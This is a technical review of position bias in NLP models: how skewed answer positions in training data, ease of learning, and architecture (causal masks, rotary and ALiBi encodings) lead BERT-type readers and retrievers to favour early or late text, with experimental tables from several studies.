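| Training data | NewsQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 69.94 | 78.79 |
| First-sentence answers only | 27.99 | 56.79 |
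| Later answers only | 56.15 | 49.59 |

Within each data set, the two filtered training sets were the same size (17,000 questions for NewsQA and 40,000 for NaturalQuestions), so their scores can be compared with each other. The drop from the full set's score is partly due to having less training data, but how much is unknown. Scores also depend on where the test answers are. Training on first-sentence answers lowered scores more in NewsQA, and training on later answers lowered them more in NaturalQuestions, possibly because NaturalQuestions has a larger share of its test answers in first sentences.

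### Position relative to the question's words

Shinoda and colleagues filtered by relative position instead. Their measure d is the signed distance between the answer and the nearest overlap word, negative when that word comes before the answer and zero when the answer contains it. They count function words such as "in" and "is" as overlap words because these can also help a reader find the answer. They left out questions with no single value of d, such as those with one overlap word directly before the answer and another directly after it.

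One example asks how often Notre Dame's the Juggler is published. The passage begins "The other magazine, The Juggler, is released twice a year", and the answer is "twice", which is word 7 counting from zero. The question and the passage share "the" (words 0 and 3), "Juggler" (word 4) and "is" (word 5). Their distances from "twice" are −7, −4, −3 and −2. The nearest shared word is "is", so d = −2, and a reader who found "is" would look to the right for the answer.

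The experiment uses four training sets from SQuAD: answers to the right of the nearest overlap word (d ≤ −1, 33,256 questions), answers directly next to it on either side (|d| = 1, 30,003), answers that contain an overlap word (d = 0, 21,266), and answers to its left (d ≥ 1, 25,191). The |d| = 1 set, whose condition some copies of the paper misprint as "d = 1", overlaps with the two one-sided sets. The table gives BERT's F1 on development questions grouped by d, with positions that occurred in training in bold.

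| Test questions | Trained on all of SQuAD | Trained on d ≤ −1 | Trained on \|d\| = 1 | Trained on d = 0 | Trained on d ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ −3 | **82.19** | **78.17** | 65.62 | 60.75 | 68.03 |
| d = −2 | **90.82** | **88.34** | 77.69 | 67.94 | 74.63 |
| d = −1 | **90.25** | **88.38** | **88.70** | 73.11 | 74.08 |
| d = 0 | **86.47** | 67.82 | 69.96 | **82.85** | 63.21 |
| d = 1 | **92.49** | 71.62 | **90.88** | 67.72 | **90.28** |
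| d = 2 | **90.14** | 77.22 | 80.84 | 64.74 | **89.44** |
| d ≥ 3 | **81.43** | 69.54 | 66.42 | 52.88 | **75.42** |

The filtered models scored between 0.7 and 6 points below the model trained on all examples when answers were in positions that occurred in their training sets, and between 9 and 29 points below it when they were in positions that did not. For instance, training on d ≤ −1 lowered F1 at d = 1 from 92.49 to 71.62. Training on |d| = 1 lowered F1 at d = −2 from 90.82 to 77.69, even though the training set included answers on the same side of the overlap word, only one word closer to it.

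Shinoda and colleagues compare these models with one trained on the full set, which is about three to four times as large, and have no random samples of matching size. Their table allows a better comparison between the models trained on d ≤ −1 and d ≥ 1, since these sets are mirror images of fairly similar size. At d = 1, the model trained on d ≥ 1 scored 90.28 and the model trained on d ≤ −1 scored 71.62, although the second had about 8,000 more examples. At d = −1, the model trained on d ≤ −1 scored 88.38 and the other scored 74.08. Each model scored 6 to 19 points higher than the other in every position on its own side, which a difference in the amount of data cannot explain. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) later used this kind of design for search models and removed the size problem by matching their training sets in size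 and document length.

Content is harder to rule out as an explanation because Shinoda and colleagues ran no equivalent of the sentence shuffle, which rearranges the text and keeps the questions. Selecting for d = 0 probably also selects for longer answers, since a long phrase is more likely to contain a word like "the" or "of". The weak results between that set and the others may therefore partly reflect answer length. Filtering by side could also favour some ways of phrasing a fact over others, such as "in 1924" over "1924 was the year".

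The losses are much smaller than in the first-sentence experiments, where F1 on unseen positions fell to 12. One likely reason is that the relative cue narrows the search less. A passage has only one first sentence, but it can contain dozens of words that also occur in the question. A model that has learned to look to the right of such a word still has to read the text to decide which of them to use.

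### From filtered sets to ordinary ones

Filtering shows that a positional cue can cause a model to fail on answers elsewhere, but all three studies of SQuAD kept only training examples whose answers shared one position. Ko and colleagues report that BERT trained on the full set, where 32% of the answers are in the first sentence, scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the rest. When all the training answers shared one position, the gap was 74 points. None of the three studies trained models on sets in between, with 60% or 90% of answers in the favoured position, so the results don't show how much skew it takes to cause harm. The similar scores on the full set also don't prove that BERT ignored position, since slightly easier later answers could hide a mild preference for the first sentence.

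For relative position, the model trained on all of SQuAD did have a gap, scoring above 90 when the nearest overlap word was one or two words away and about 82 when it was further off. Shinoda and colleagues link this to the number of training examples in each position, but the link is loose. By their counts, at most 28,444 answers have |d| = 2, so at least one of d = −2 and d = 2 has fewer training examples than d = 0, which has 21,266. Yet F1 was about four points higher at both than at d = 0. Answers far from any word in the question may simply be harder to find.

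These experiments all use models that mark the start and end of an answer in the passage. Ko and colleagues expected models that write out their answers to be less affected, but did not test any. In *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such a model, Google's FlanT5-large, on two unfiltered sets of conversational questions. They measured each answer's position relative to the previous answer, as the distance between the parts of the source text that support the two answers. They split the test questions into those that follow the usual positional pattern of the training data and those that don't, and scored answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer.

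| Data set and test questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARD, usual positions | 34.0 | 67.5 | 33.5 |
| CANARD, other positions | 17.3 | 20.8 | 3.5 |
| CoQAR, usual positions | 47.4 | 64.6 | 17.2 |
| CoQAR, other positions | 39.8 | 51.9 | 12.1 |

On CANARD, fine-tuning raised scores almost ten times as much for questions with answers in the usual positions as for the others. On CoQAR the two gains were much closer. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts in the training data. If they are right, ordinary skew in answer positions can matter, and having the model write out the answer does not prevent the problem. But the two groups contain different questions, and those with answers in the usual positions scored higher even before fine-tuning, by 17 points on CANARD, so they may be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to position.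 Fine-tuning a second copy of FlanT5 on the same number of questions, with answer positions balanced, would show how much of the gain depends on the skew.

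## Why models learn to rely on position

A model trained only on examples whose answer is in the first sentence could learn to match the meaning of the question to the text, which would work on those examples and on others. Models often learn a positional rule instead. To explain why, researchers have studied how easy such rules are to learn, where the answers fall in the training data, and how transformers pass information between tokens.

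### Ease of learning

Examples that reward a positional rule often reward other shortcuts as well. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three:

- *Answer position:* look in the first sentence.
- *Word matching:* look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- *Type matching:* choose the only person, date or other entity of the kind the question asks for.

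They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions from SQuAD and NaturalQuestions where all three shortcuts work, then tested them on questions where only one does. Both models did best on the questions where only position works, on both data sets and throughout training. Their scores on these questions rose steeply in the first several hundred steps.

This preference for position is surprising because position only narrows the search to one sentence, while type matching picks out the answer itself. But the models also did better when only word matching or only type matching worked than when none of the three cues did, so they had learned to use all three.

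To measure ease of learning, Shinoda and colleagues used minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the correct answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. If a model soon learns to predict the answers, few bits are needed. They estimated it with an online code, which splits the training set into portions, trains a new model on all the portions so far, and uses that model's predictions to encode the answers in the next portion:

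L = Σ_{i=0}^{S−1} Σ_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} −log₂ p_{θ_i}(y_n | x_n).

Here x_n is a question with its passage, y_n is the answer, and S is the number of portions. The first i portions contain t_i examples, and θ_i denotes the parameters of the model trained on them. No trained model exists for the first portion, so every possible answer gets the same probability.

Suppose a data set has eight questions in groups of two, two and four, and each question has 16 possible answers. The table shows the probability the model assigns to each correct answer, and the resulting loss, for an easy and a hard version of the data.

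| Portion | Easy: probability | Easy: bits | Hard: probability | Hard: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two questions | 1/16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1/16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Next two | 1/4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1/8 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Last four | 1/2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1/4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Total | | 16 | | 22 |

A model that learned nothing would need 32 bits for either version.

Shinoda and colleagues applied this measure to sets of questions for which only one shortcut works. Each SQuAD set had 1,400 questions, and each NaturalQuestions set had 4,000. The results are in kilobits, and a lower number means the shortcut is easier to learn.

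| Shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | NaturalQuestions, BERT | NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

On NaturalQuestions, BERT's description length was about 1.6 bits per question when position gave the answer and about 3 bits when either of the other shortcuts did. On SQuAD, the difference between position and word matching was small for BERT, while RoBERTa found word matching easier to learn. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learns word matching better than BERT does. But RoBERTa relied more on position on SQuAD in the earlier test, so description length doesn't always predict which shortcut a model will rely on.

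The description would also be shorter if questions about opening sentences were simpler. Shuffling the sentences, as Ko and colleagues did, would show how much of the reduction in length comes from position.

Shinoda and colleagues also studied the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For each shortcut, they trained a model on examples where only that shortcut works. They then shifted the model's parameters in two random directions and calculated the loss on examples where all three shortcuts work. The loss was lower around the model trained on the position shortcut, and it stayed low over a wider area. Training reduces the loss by moving the parameters in small steps, so it can reach a wide, deep region of low loss more easily than a narrow one. This evidence is only suggestive, because BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and the plots cover just two random directions.

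Shinoda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer counterexamples to prevent, although earlier work that they cite found the opposite in simple grammatical tasks. They trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions in which the share of answers outside the first sentence ranged from 0 to 100%. At 0%, BERT did much better on first-sentence answers than on others. At 70%, it did equally well on both. In multiple-choice question answering, the scores became equal at 80% counterexamples for a shortcut that links a particular word to the right option, and at 90% for choosing the option that shares the most words with the text. For word matching and type matching in SQuAD, a gap remained at almost every share.

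A simpler explanation for the 70% figure may be that it is close to no skew at all. If answers were spread evenly over a passage of four sentences, 75% would be outside the first. The figure is also close to the 68% in SQuAD's own training set. This would explain why Ko and colleagues found equal scores after training BERT on the full set. A remaining gap doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut either, because a question that shares a long phrase with the answer sentence may also be easier for a model that uses no shortcut.

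In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) offer an account of how an easy rule can keep a model from learning a better one. They studied word matching and type matching, not position. They built two data sets from SQuAD in which each question has an easy version that a shortcut can solve and a hard version that requires recognising a paraphrase. For a question asking when Luther graduated, the easy passage contains a single date, but the hard one also gives the year he entered university, so the model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree".

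On the type-matching data, BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy versions and 350 with the hard ones. The easy versions also required less capacity. When Lai and colleagues blocked part of BERT's last layer, it needed 96 working units to reach 91% on the easy versions and 384 on the hard ones. Some of this advantage may come from shorter passages, because the researchers made these easy versions by deleting sentences.

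Lai and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of the easy and hard versions. Scores on easy questions rose first in every mixture, but later progress depended on the proportions. When 10% of the type-matching questions were easy, the gap between BiDAF's scores on easy and hard questions peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24. When 90% were easy, BiDAF soon scored about 85% on the easy questions, but its score on the hard ones barely changed over the next 800 steps. It reached 55% on hard questions after training on this mixture, compared with 69% after training on hard questions alone. They suggest that once a shortcut solves most of the training questions, the few remaining errors have too little influence on the parameters. The same could happen with position, which models also pick up early, but they did not test this.

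### The training data

Ease of learning doesn't explain why one model favours the beginning of a text and another the end. The best evidence on that comes from search models. Many of them learn from MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing queries with passages that answer them.

*Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues, 2021) reports that answers in MS MARCO cluster near the start of the passage, while those in SQuAD 2.0 are spread fairly evenly across the passage's length. MS MARCO's annotators saw ten passages with each question, which may have led them to choose passages with early answers. In a separate study, annotators who saw one passage at a time selected answers evenly across it.

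To remove the skew, Hofstätter and colleagues rotated each passage by cutting it at a random word and swapping the two parts. They trained rankers on original or rotated passages and tested them on both. One BERT ranker reads the query and passage together, and the other turns each into a separate vector. The rankers are scored by nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results. If only one passage is relevant and it is at rank r, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

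| Ranker | Training passages | Original test | Rotated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, query and passage together | Original | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| BERT, query and passage together | Rotated | 0.416 | 0.415 |
| BERT, separate vectors | Original | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| BERT, separate vectors | Rotated | 0.362 | 0.364 |

After training on the original passages, both rankers scored lower on rotated ones, by 8.6% and 11.8% (the paper reports 9.4% and 13.4%, which are percentages of the lower scores). Training on rotated passages removed the difference. Rotation also breaks the text at one point, but this seems to matter little, because the first ranker lost only 0.7% on SQuAD.

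The skew also affected the word vectors of a third ranker, a small transformer called TK. Hofstätter and colleagues compared TK's vectors for the same word in different passages. When the word was at different positions, the similarity between its vectors was lower by an average of 0.176 after training on the original MS MARCO passages, but by only 0.021 after training on rotated ones.

Relevant passages also tend to come early in whole documents. Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, estimated that 86% of relevant passages in MS MARCO documents start within the first 477 tokens. They built a test collection in which the relevant passage never starts before token 512. Many rankers trained on MS MARCO did poorly on it, and some did no better than a random ordering. A simpler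 method, which scores each chunk of a document separately and keeps the highest score regardless of chunk order, did well even without further training. After fine-tuning on similar documents, the rankers that had done poorly beat this method by 13% to 28%, so they could use late text, but training on MS MARCO had not taught them to.

### Choosing the skew

Yu and colleagues controlled the skew directly. They trained dense retrievers, which represent each query and each document as a single vector and rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. During training, the model has to pick out the document d⁺ that belongs to query q from a batch. With s for the similarity of two vectors and τ for a fixed constant (here 0.05), the probability of the right choice is

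P(d⁺ | q) = exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ_d exp(s(q, d)/τ).

BERT uses the same kind of formula to choose the first token of an answer, with tokens as the options instead of documents. In both cases, training raises the probability of the correct option and reinforces any feature that helps identify it. If the relevant text is always at the beginning of a document, a retriever can do well by building its document vectors mostly from that part.

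The size of the position effect in retrievers is a poor guide to its size in extraction, because the tasks differ in two ways. An extraction model chooses between places in a text, so it can favour the first sentence regardless of its content. A retriever chooses between whole documents, which all have beginnings, so it would do no better than chance using position alone and still has to match content to the query. A retriever also has to compress each document into one vector, whereas an extraction model keeps a vector for every token.

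Yu and colleagues took English Wikipedia articles of between 256 and 8,192 characters and divided each into three equal parts. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, write queries that only one part was supposed to answer. Three ranking models then scored each part against the query. The researchers kept a query only if all three models scored the intended part at least 0.3 above each of the other two. Of 2.9 million queries, 481,236 passed.

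In a separate check, a language model judged that only the intended part contained the answer for 90% of a sample of these queries, compared with 51% for queries whose intended part had not ranked first with all three models. No human checked the data, and even if the 90% is right, about one in ten of these queries lacked a clear position.

Of the queries that passed, 70% concerned the beginning of the article, so the researchers drew samples of equal size. Three training sets are skewed, with the evidence always at the beginning in one, in the middle in another and at the end in the third. Each has 40,945 examples, 8,189 from each of five length ranges. A fourth set has 40,935 examples spread evenly over the three positions. The researchers fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set, for a total of 32 runs. The models include BERT-type encoders and left-to-right decoders, with several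 kinds of position encoding.

Rankings followed the training data in all eight models, which a general preference for early text could not produce. ModernBERT-large, a newer BERT-type model with rotary encodings, shows the reversal clearly on a test of web documents called FineWeb-PosQ:

| Training evidence | nDCG@10, evidence at beginning | nDCG@10, evidence at end | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
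| Beginning | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.426 |
| End | 0.475 | 0.743 | 0.361 |

The sensitivity index is one minus the lowest score over the highest, across all the positions tested:

PSI = 1 − min(s) / max(s).

For the model trained on beginnings, the index is 1 − 0.447/0.778, or about 0.43, so it scored 43% lower in its worst position than in its best. An index of 0 means equal scores everywhere. A retriever that fails everywhere also gets 0, so the index is only informative alongside the average score.

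Training ModernBERT-large on evenly spread evidence lowered its index to 0.116 and gave it its highest average score, 0.675, compared with at most 0.647 after skewed training. Across all models and three benchmarks, the index was 56% to 87% lower after balanced training than in the most sensitive of the three skewed models. Compared with the least sensitive one, often the one trained on evidence in the middle, the published scores give reductions of 23% to 76%. Neither comparison shows how much balancing would help an ordinary retriever, because its training data are less skewed than sets with every answer in one position.

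The beginnings of Wikipedia articles differ from their endings in content, so the models could have learned to prefer introductory content rather than early position. To test this, Yu and colleagues placed the same evidence at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical documents. In ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B models trained on skewed data, physical position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores. After balanced training, it accounted for at most 2%. Content still mattered in some cases, accounting for 28% of the variation in Qwen3 trained on beginnings. The preference also appeared in six languages absent from the fine-tuning data, so it probably did not come from GPT-4o-mini's English phrasing.

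Models that favor the beginning of a document can score higher on standard benchmarks. On three of them, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.393, and models trained on balanced data averaged 0.345. The advantage came from FEVER and HotpotQA, where most of the evidence is near the start of the document. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the balanced models scored 0.393 and the models trained on beginnings scored 0.351.

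### The architecture

Transformers can favour some positions even when the training data don't. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the causal mask and the position encoding, since the other operations in a left-to-right transformer treat a token the same way at every position. The paper's experiment, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, suggests that causal attention generally favours distant text, while rotary encodings generally favour nearby text.

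The causal mask has this effect because information can only flow forwards. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer with only attention layers. If there are three tokens and each attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, then after one layer a third of the last token's content comes from each token. But half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so after two layers the last token's content is 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After ten layers, 99.8% comes from the first.

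Wu and colleagues prove that the share of every token after the first shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, whatever the text contains, as long as the query and key weights stay bounded and the value weights don't grow without limit as depth increases.

Distance penalties pull the other way. With an ALiBi-type penalty of slope m and t layers, the analysis puts the greatest total influence at a distance of

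x* = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back. For 12 layers, this is about 18 tokens if the slope is 1/2 and about 186 if it is 1/16. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, so deeper networks put more weight on early text.

Rotary encodings also reduce attention with distance, but much more slowly. The theorem assumes that the model uses only its slowest-rotating pair of features and that the angles between queries and keys are small. Attention then falls roughly as exp(−c · distance² · θ²), where c is a constant and θ is the rotation per token. For a typical θ of 1/10,000, the exponent at a distance of 1,000 tokens is only −0.01c.

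Real models don't end up drawing everything from the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that a token keeps part of its own content. They replace the attention matrix A of each layer with

R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the weight of attention. If λ is 0.2 in the three-token example, then after ten layers the last token draws 54% of its content from the first token, 22% from the second and 24% from itself. The middle token now has the least influence. A constant λ only delays the collapse onto the first token. In a network of unlimited depth, the weights have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. But real networks have a limited number of layers, so they can keep a U-shaped pattern,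 with more influence at both ends than in the middle.

Across 30 combinations of models and data sets, this theory predicted how much each token influences the output better than attention alone did, reducing the average mismatch from 0.62 to 0.09. But the predictions use attention patterns and mixing weights measured in trained models, so they reflect whatever those models learned about position in pretraining. The close fit therefore doesn't show that architecture alone produces the pattern.

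Wu and colleagues varied architecture and data separately in a small experiment. Attention-only networks received eight labelled items and had to give the label of the item that matched a query. When the matching item could appear at any position during training, deeper networks still favoured early items more than shallower ones did. When it was always first or last, two-layer networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, and accuracy was lowest in the middle. This U-shaped pattern did not appear when the training data were balanced or skewed in the other ways they tried. A causal network without position encodings learned to favour only the first position. Wu and colleagues conclude that the causal mask biases networks towards early text but doesn't let them learn to favour an arbitrary position.

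### Data and architecture compared

The theorems about causal masks don't apply to BERT-type encoders, the main models tested in the question-answering experiments, because these encoders have no causal mask. Yet some encoders also favour early text. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document in many different orders. In two encoder models built to produce document vectors, the document's vector best represented whichever article came first.

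One of these models takes the document's vector from a special token at the start, and that token attended most to the first 128 or so tokens of text. Schuhmacher and colleagues conclude that this attention pattern only partly explains the bias. The pattern may itself result from training, since both models had already been fine-tuned.

Yu and colleagues separate the two influences better by training each model architecture on each kind of data. On SQuAD-PosQ, a test built from SQuAD, the sensitivity index ranged from 0.17 to 0.59 after training on skewed data and from 0.07 to 0.14 after training on balanced data. Most of these retrievers' sensitivity therefore came from the skew in the fine-tuning data. The remaining sensitivity could come from architecture, pretraining or differences in difficulty between the test questions.

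One of the eight models, TinyLlama-NoPE, has no explicit position encoding, but it still learned the positional preference in its training data. Its index was 0.56 after training on beginnings, 0.39 after training on endings and 0.13 after balanced training. It has a causal mask, and Haviv and colleagues found that models can infer absolute position from such a mask. It also takes its document vector from the last token, which gives the end of the text a special role. This may be why it could learn to favour endings, unlike the small causal network in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

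A model with no position signal should be unable to learn such a preference. Yu and colleagues tested this by fixing BERT's position embeddings at zero throughout fine-tuning. They measured the slope of nDCG@10 across six answer positions, from early to late. In normal BERT, the slope was −0.030 after training on beginnings and +0.048 after training on endings. Without position embeddings, both slopes were close to zero, and the model still retrieved documents, scoring 0.39 to 0.47. At least in BERT, skewed data can create a directional preference only if the architecture supplies position information.

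The models had slight positional biases before fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues measured these by comparing the vector of a whole document with the vectors of its ten equal segments. In ModernBERT-base, the similarities differed by at most 0.032, with early segments slightly closer to the whole. After training on beginnings, the largest difference was 0.259. Qwen3-0.6B relied most on the last part of a document before fine-tuning and on the first part after training on beginnings.

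Some preferences remained after fine-tuning, however. In another test, the researchers moved the relevant text to ten places in a document and measured the similarity between the query's vector and the document's. Similarity followed the training data in five of the eight models. For GPT-2-medium, it was highest with the text in the last place, whether the model had trained on beginnings, middles or endings. It peaked at the sixth place for BERT trained on endings, and at the first for TinyLlama-NoPE trained on middles. The rankings still followed the training data in all eight models.

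For fine-tuned retrievers, the data therefore explain the direction of the bias and most of its size, while the architecture provides position information and adds weaker biases. The roles of data and architecture are less clear in question answering. BiDAF, BERT and XLNet all failed in the experiments by Ko and colleagues, which supports a large role for the data, but those experiments did not isolate the effect of architecture.

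## Moving the text at test time

Skewed training sets show how a positional cue can affect a model, but few real data sets are that skewed. To test whether a model trained on ordinary data relies on position, researchers can keep the model fixed and move the relevant text in the test set. If the words stay the same and accuracy falls, the model depended on something the move changed. That could be position, but moving text often also lengthens the input, repeats part of it or breaks its coherence.

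### Repeating a sentence

To move names without putting unrelated text around them, Ben Amor and colleagues repeated each test sentence up to ten times, with BERT's separator token between copies, and scored each copy separately. In a ten-word sentence, a name at word 3 appears again at position 102 in the tenth copy, with the same words around it. They used only sentences from the middle half of the length distribution, to exclude unusually short and long ones.

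The table gives F1 for entity recognition. ELECTRA and ERNIE are BERT-like encoders that were pretrained differently, and RoFormer is a BERT-like model with rotary encodings. GPT-2 and BLOOM process text from left to right.

| Model | Position encoding | CoNLL03, sentence alone | CoNLL03, fifth copy | CoNLL03, tenth copy | OntoNotes, sentence alone | OntoNotes, tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
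| BERT | Absolute | 90.66 | 89.04 | 88.35 | 83.89 | 81.76 |
| ELECTRA | Absolute | 91.0 | 84.9 | 83.91 | 84.49 | 78.6 |
| ERNIE | Absolute | 90.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 84.65 | 81.3 |
| GPT-2 | Absolute | 79.16 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 63.6 | 53.21 |
| BERT (key) | Relative | 90.47 | 85.77 | 85.53 | 84.53 | 79.0 |
| BERT (key and query) | Relative | 90.32 | 85.25 | 85.04 | 84.27 | 79.3 |
| RoFormer | Rotary | 85.34 | 82.7 | 81.38 | 79.81 | 76.36 |
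| BLOOM | ALiBi | 75.15 | 70.87 | 68.8 | 62.47 | 58.81 |

Every model did worse on the later copies. The two versions of BERT with relative encodings lost about 5 points on each data set, while standard BERT lost just over 2. Ben Amor and colleagues suggest that relative encodings may generalise less well to long inputs in this kind of task. But the four models with absolute encodings lost from 2.3 to 35.9 points on CoNLL03. That range is much wider than the differences between types of encoding, so pretraining and architecture evidently matter too.

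GPT-2's collapse is surprising because repetition should help it. In the first copy, GPT-2 can use only the words before a name, but by the second it has already processed the whole sentence. Its results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 11 points at the tenth copy.

On OntoNotes, recall fell more than precision for most of the encodings, but not for standard BERT. This happens when a model marks fewer names, rather than more wrong ones. If a text contains 100 names and a model marks 90, of which 81 are right, precision is 90% and recall is 81%. If the model then drops a fifth of its answers, right and wrong alike, it marks 72 names and gets about 65 right. Precision is still 90%, but recall falls to 65%. A name tagged with the wrong type, like "Bitar" in the paper's opening example, lowers both scores, because it counts as a wrong organisation and a missed person.

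Ben Amor and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to position bias, which they say makes it harder to find names that appear late in the text. Ordinary uncertainty could also lower recall. In OntoNotes, words outside names outnumber words in names by about eight to one, so "not a name" is the safest guess for a word in an unfamiliar place.

The results for part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, make a learned shortcut seem less likely to be the main cause. In TweeBank, the tweet data set, the four most frequent tags are spread evenly over the first 25 words, so position reveals little about the tag. Yet by the tenth copy, BERT lost 4.2 points on TweeBank, more than on CoNLL03, where person names cluster at the start. ELECTRA lost 11.3 points and GPT-2 lost 30.6. Only 0.1% of TweeBank's sequences have 50 or more words, so fine-tuning included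 few words at the positions of the late copies. On the English web data, where 5% of sequences are that long, BERT lost only 0.7 points.

### Swapping clauses

In *Position Bias Mitigation*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2021) swapped two clauses in each test document of the Chinese emotion-cause benchmark, which moved text without making the documents longer. They aimed to exchange the clause most likely to be the cause, judging by position, with the one least likely to be, judging by content.

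They drew the first position from a bell curve centred on the clause before the emotion clause, rounding to the nearest whole number. For the second, they used an existing extraction model to compare every clause with the emotion clause and took the clause with the lowest attention score. As a result, a clause with little connection to the emotion often stood where the cause usually stands. They built four adversarial test sets this way, each using a different extraction model. All four models had been trained only on the original documents.

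Ding and Kejriwal tested PAE-DGL and RTHN on rebalanced data. MANN uses several attention heads to relate each clause to the emotion clause. KAG is the model that Yan and colleagues propose. The adversarial scores below are averages over the four test sets.

| Model | F1, original | F1, adversarial | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAE-DGL | 72.4% | 49.6% | 22.8 | 31% |
| MANN | 77.1% | 48.5% | 28.6 | 37% |
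| RTHN | 76.8% | 59.3% | 17.5 | 23% |
| KAG | 77.4% | 64.3% | 13.1 | 17% |

The paper reports a relative drop of 29% for MANN, which doesn't match its original F1 of 77.1%. The other published drops agree with the scores to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Scores depended little on which model was used to choose the clauses. MANN, RTHN and KAG each scored lowest on the documents made with their own attention scores, but only by 1 to 4 points. PAE-DGL and MANN fell below the 52.4% that hand-written rules score on the original benchmark. However, Yan and colleagues did not run the rules on the swapped documents, where the rules might also have scored lower.

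The swaps may have moved fewer causes than intended. Yan and colleagues report estimating the bell curve from the data, with a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.5445. But the published position counts give a mean of about −0.7 and a variance of about 0.9, and 0.5445 is the share of causes in the clause before the emotion. With the reported curve, half of the draws fall on that clause, and nearly a quarter each fall on the emotion clause and the clause two before it. If the draws ignore where a document's own cause is, the swap changes the distance between cause and emotion in only about half of the documents. Unless Yan and colleagues filtered the documents afterwards, the drops are averages over moved and unmoved causes, and the loss on moved causes could be much larger.

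### A model that uses common knowledge

KAG (Knowledge-Aware Graph) is meant to recognise the cause of an emotion by its meaning, wherever it appears in the text. It uses ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts. KAG takes up to three keywords from each clause, adds any adjectives, and searches ConceptNet for short chains that link these words to the emotion. In one document, it linked a clause about arguments to anger through the chain "arguments, fight, angry". It discards chains with unhelpful relations such as "antonym" and keeps at most 15 per clause.

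The model then builds a graph whose nodes are the document's clauses. One kind of edge joins neighbouring clauses, and another joins the emotion clause to any clause with a chain leading to the emotion. If h_i is the vector for clause i, s_i the combined vector for its chains, h_E the vector for the emotion clause and d the number of dimensions, the strength of the second kind of edge depends on

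e_i = (h_i + s_i) · h_E / √d.

This score is high when the clause vector plus the chain vector is close to the emotion vector. The formula does not use distance in the text, although the clause vectors contain position information. Finally, KAG classifies each clause from its updated vector and that of the emotion clause.

On the original benchmark, removing the knowledge edges lowered F1 from 77.4% to 74.1%, and removing the edges between neighbours lowered it to 75.9%. Yan and colleagues did not report results for these versions on the swapped documents, so it is unclear how much of KAG's robustness comes from ConceptNet. KAG also uses a transformer to relate clauses to one another, and so does RTHN, which had the second-smallest drop.

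A chain of concepts can also lead KAG to the right clause for the wrong reason. In a document about a teacher who worried because unemployed people kept cutting through his school, KAG linked "unemployed" to "worried" through "trouble". It gave the right clause the largest weight, but the teacher was worried about the disturbance to his pupils.

### From the first sentence to the last

The cleanest test of this kind comes from search. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built 250 pairs of documents that contain the same sentences and differ only in the position of one sentence. They started from Wikipedia texts with annotated facts and turned the facts into queries, such as "Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of?" For each query, they chose an evidence sentence that names both the subject and the answer. From the rest of the text, they kept only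 sentences that mention neither. They put the evidence sentence first in one version and last in the other, then compared each retriever's scores for the two.

All six retrievers gave a higher score to the version with the evidence first. When the researchers moved the evidence sentence back one place at a time, the effect was strongest in Dragon-RoBERTa and in a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

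They measured the preference with a paired t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a t of 1.97 is statistically significant, but it requires an average difference of only 1.97/√250, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. A large t therefore shows that a preference is consistent, not that it would change many search results.

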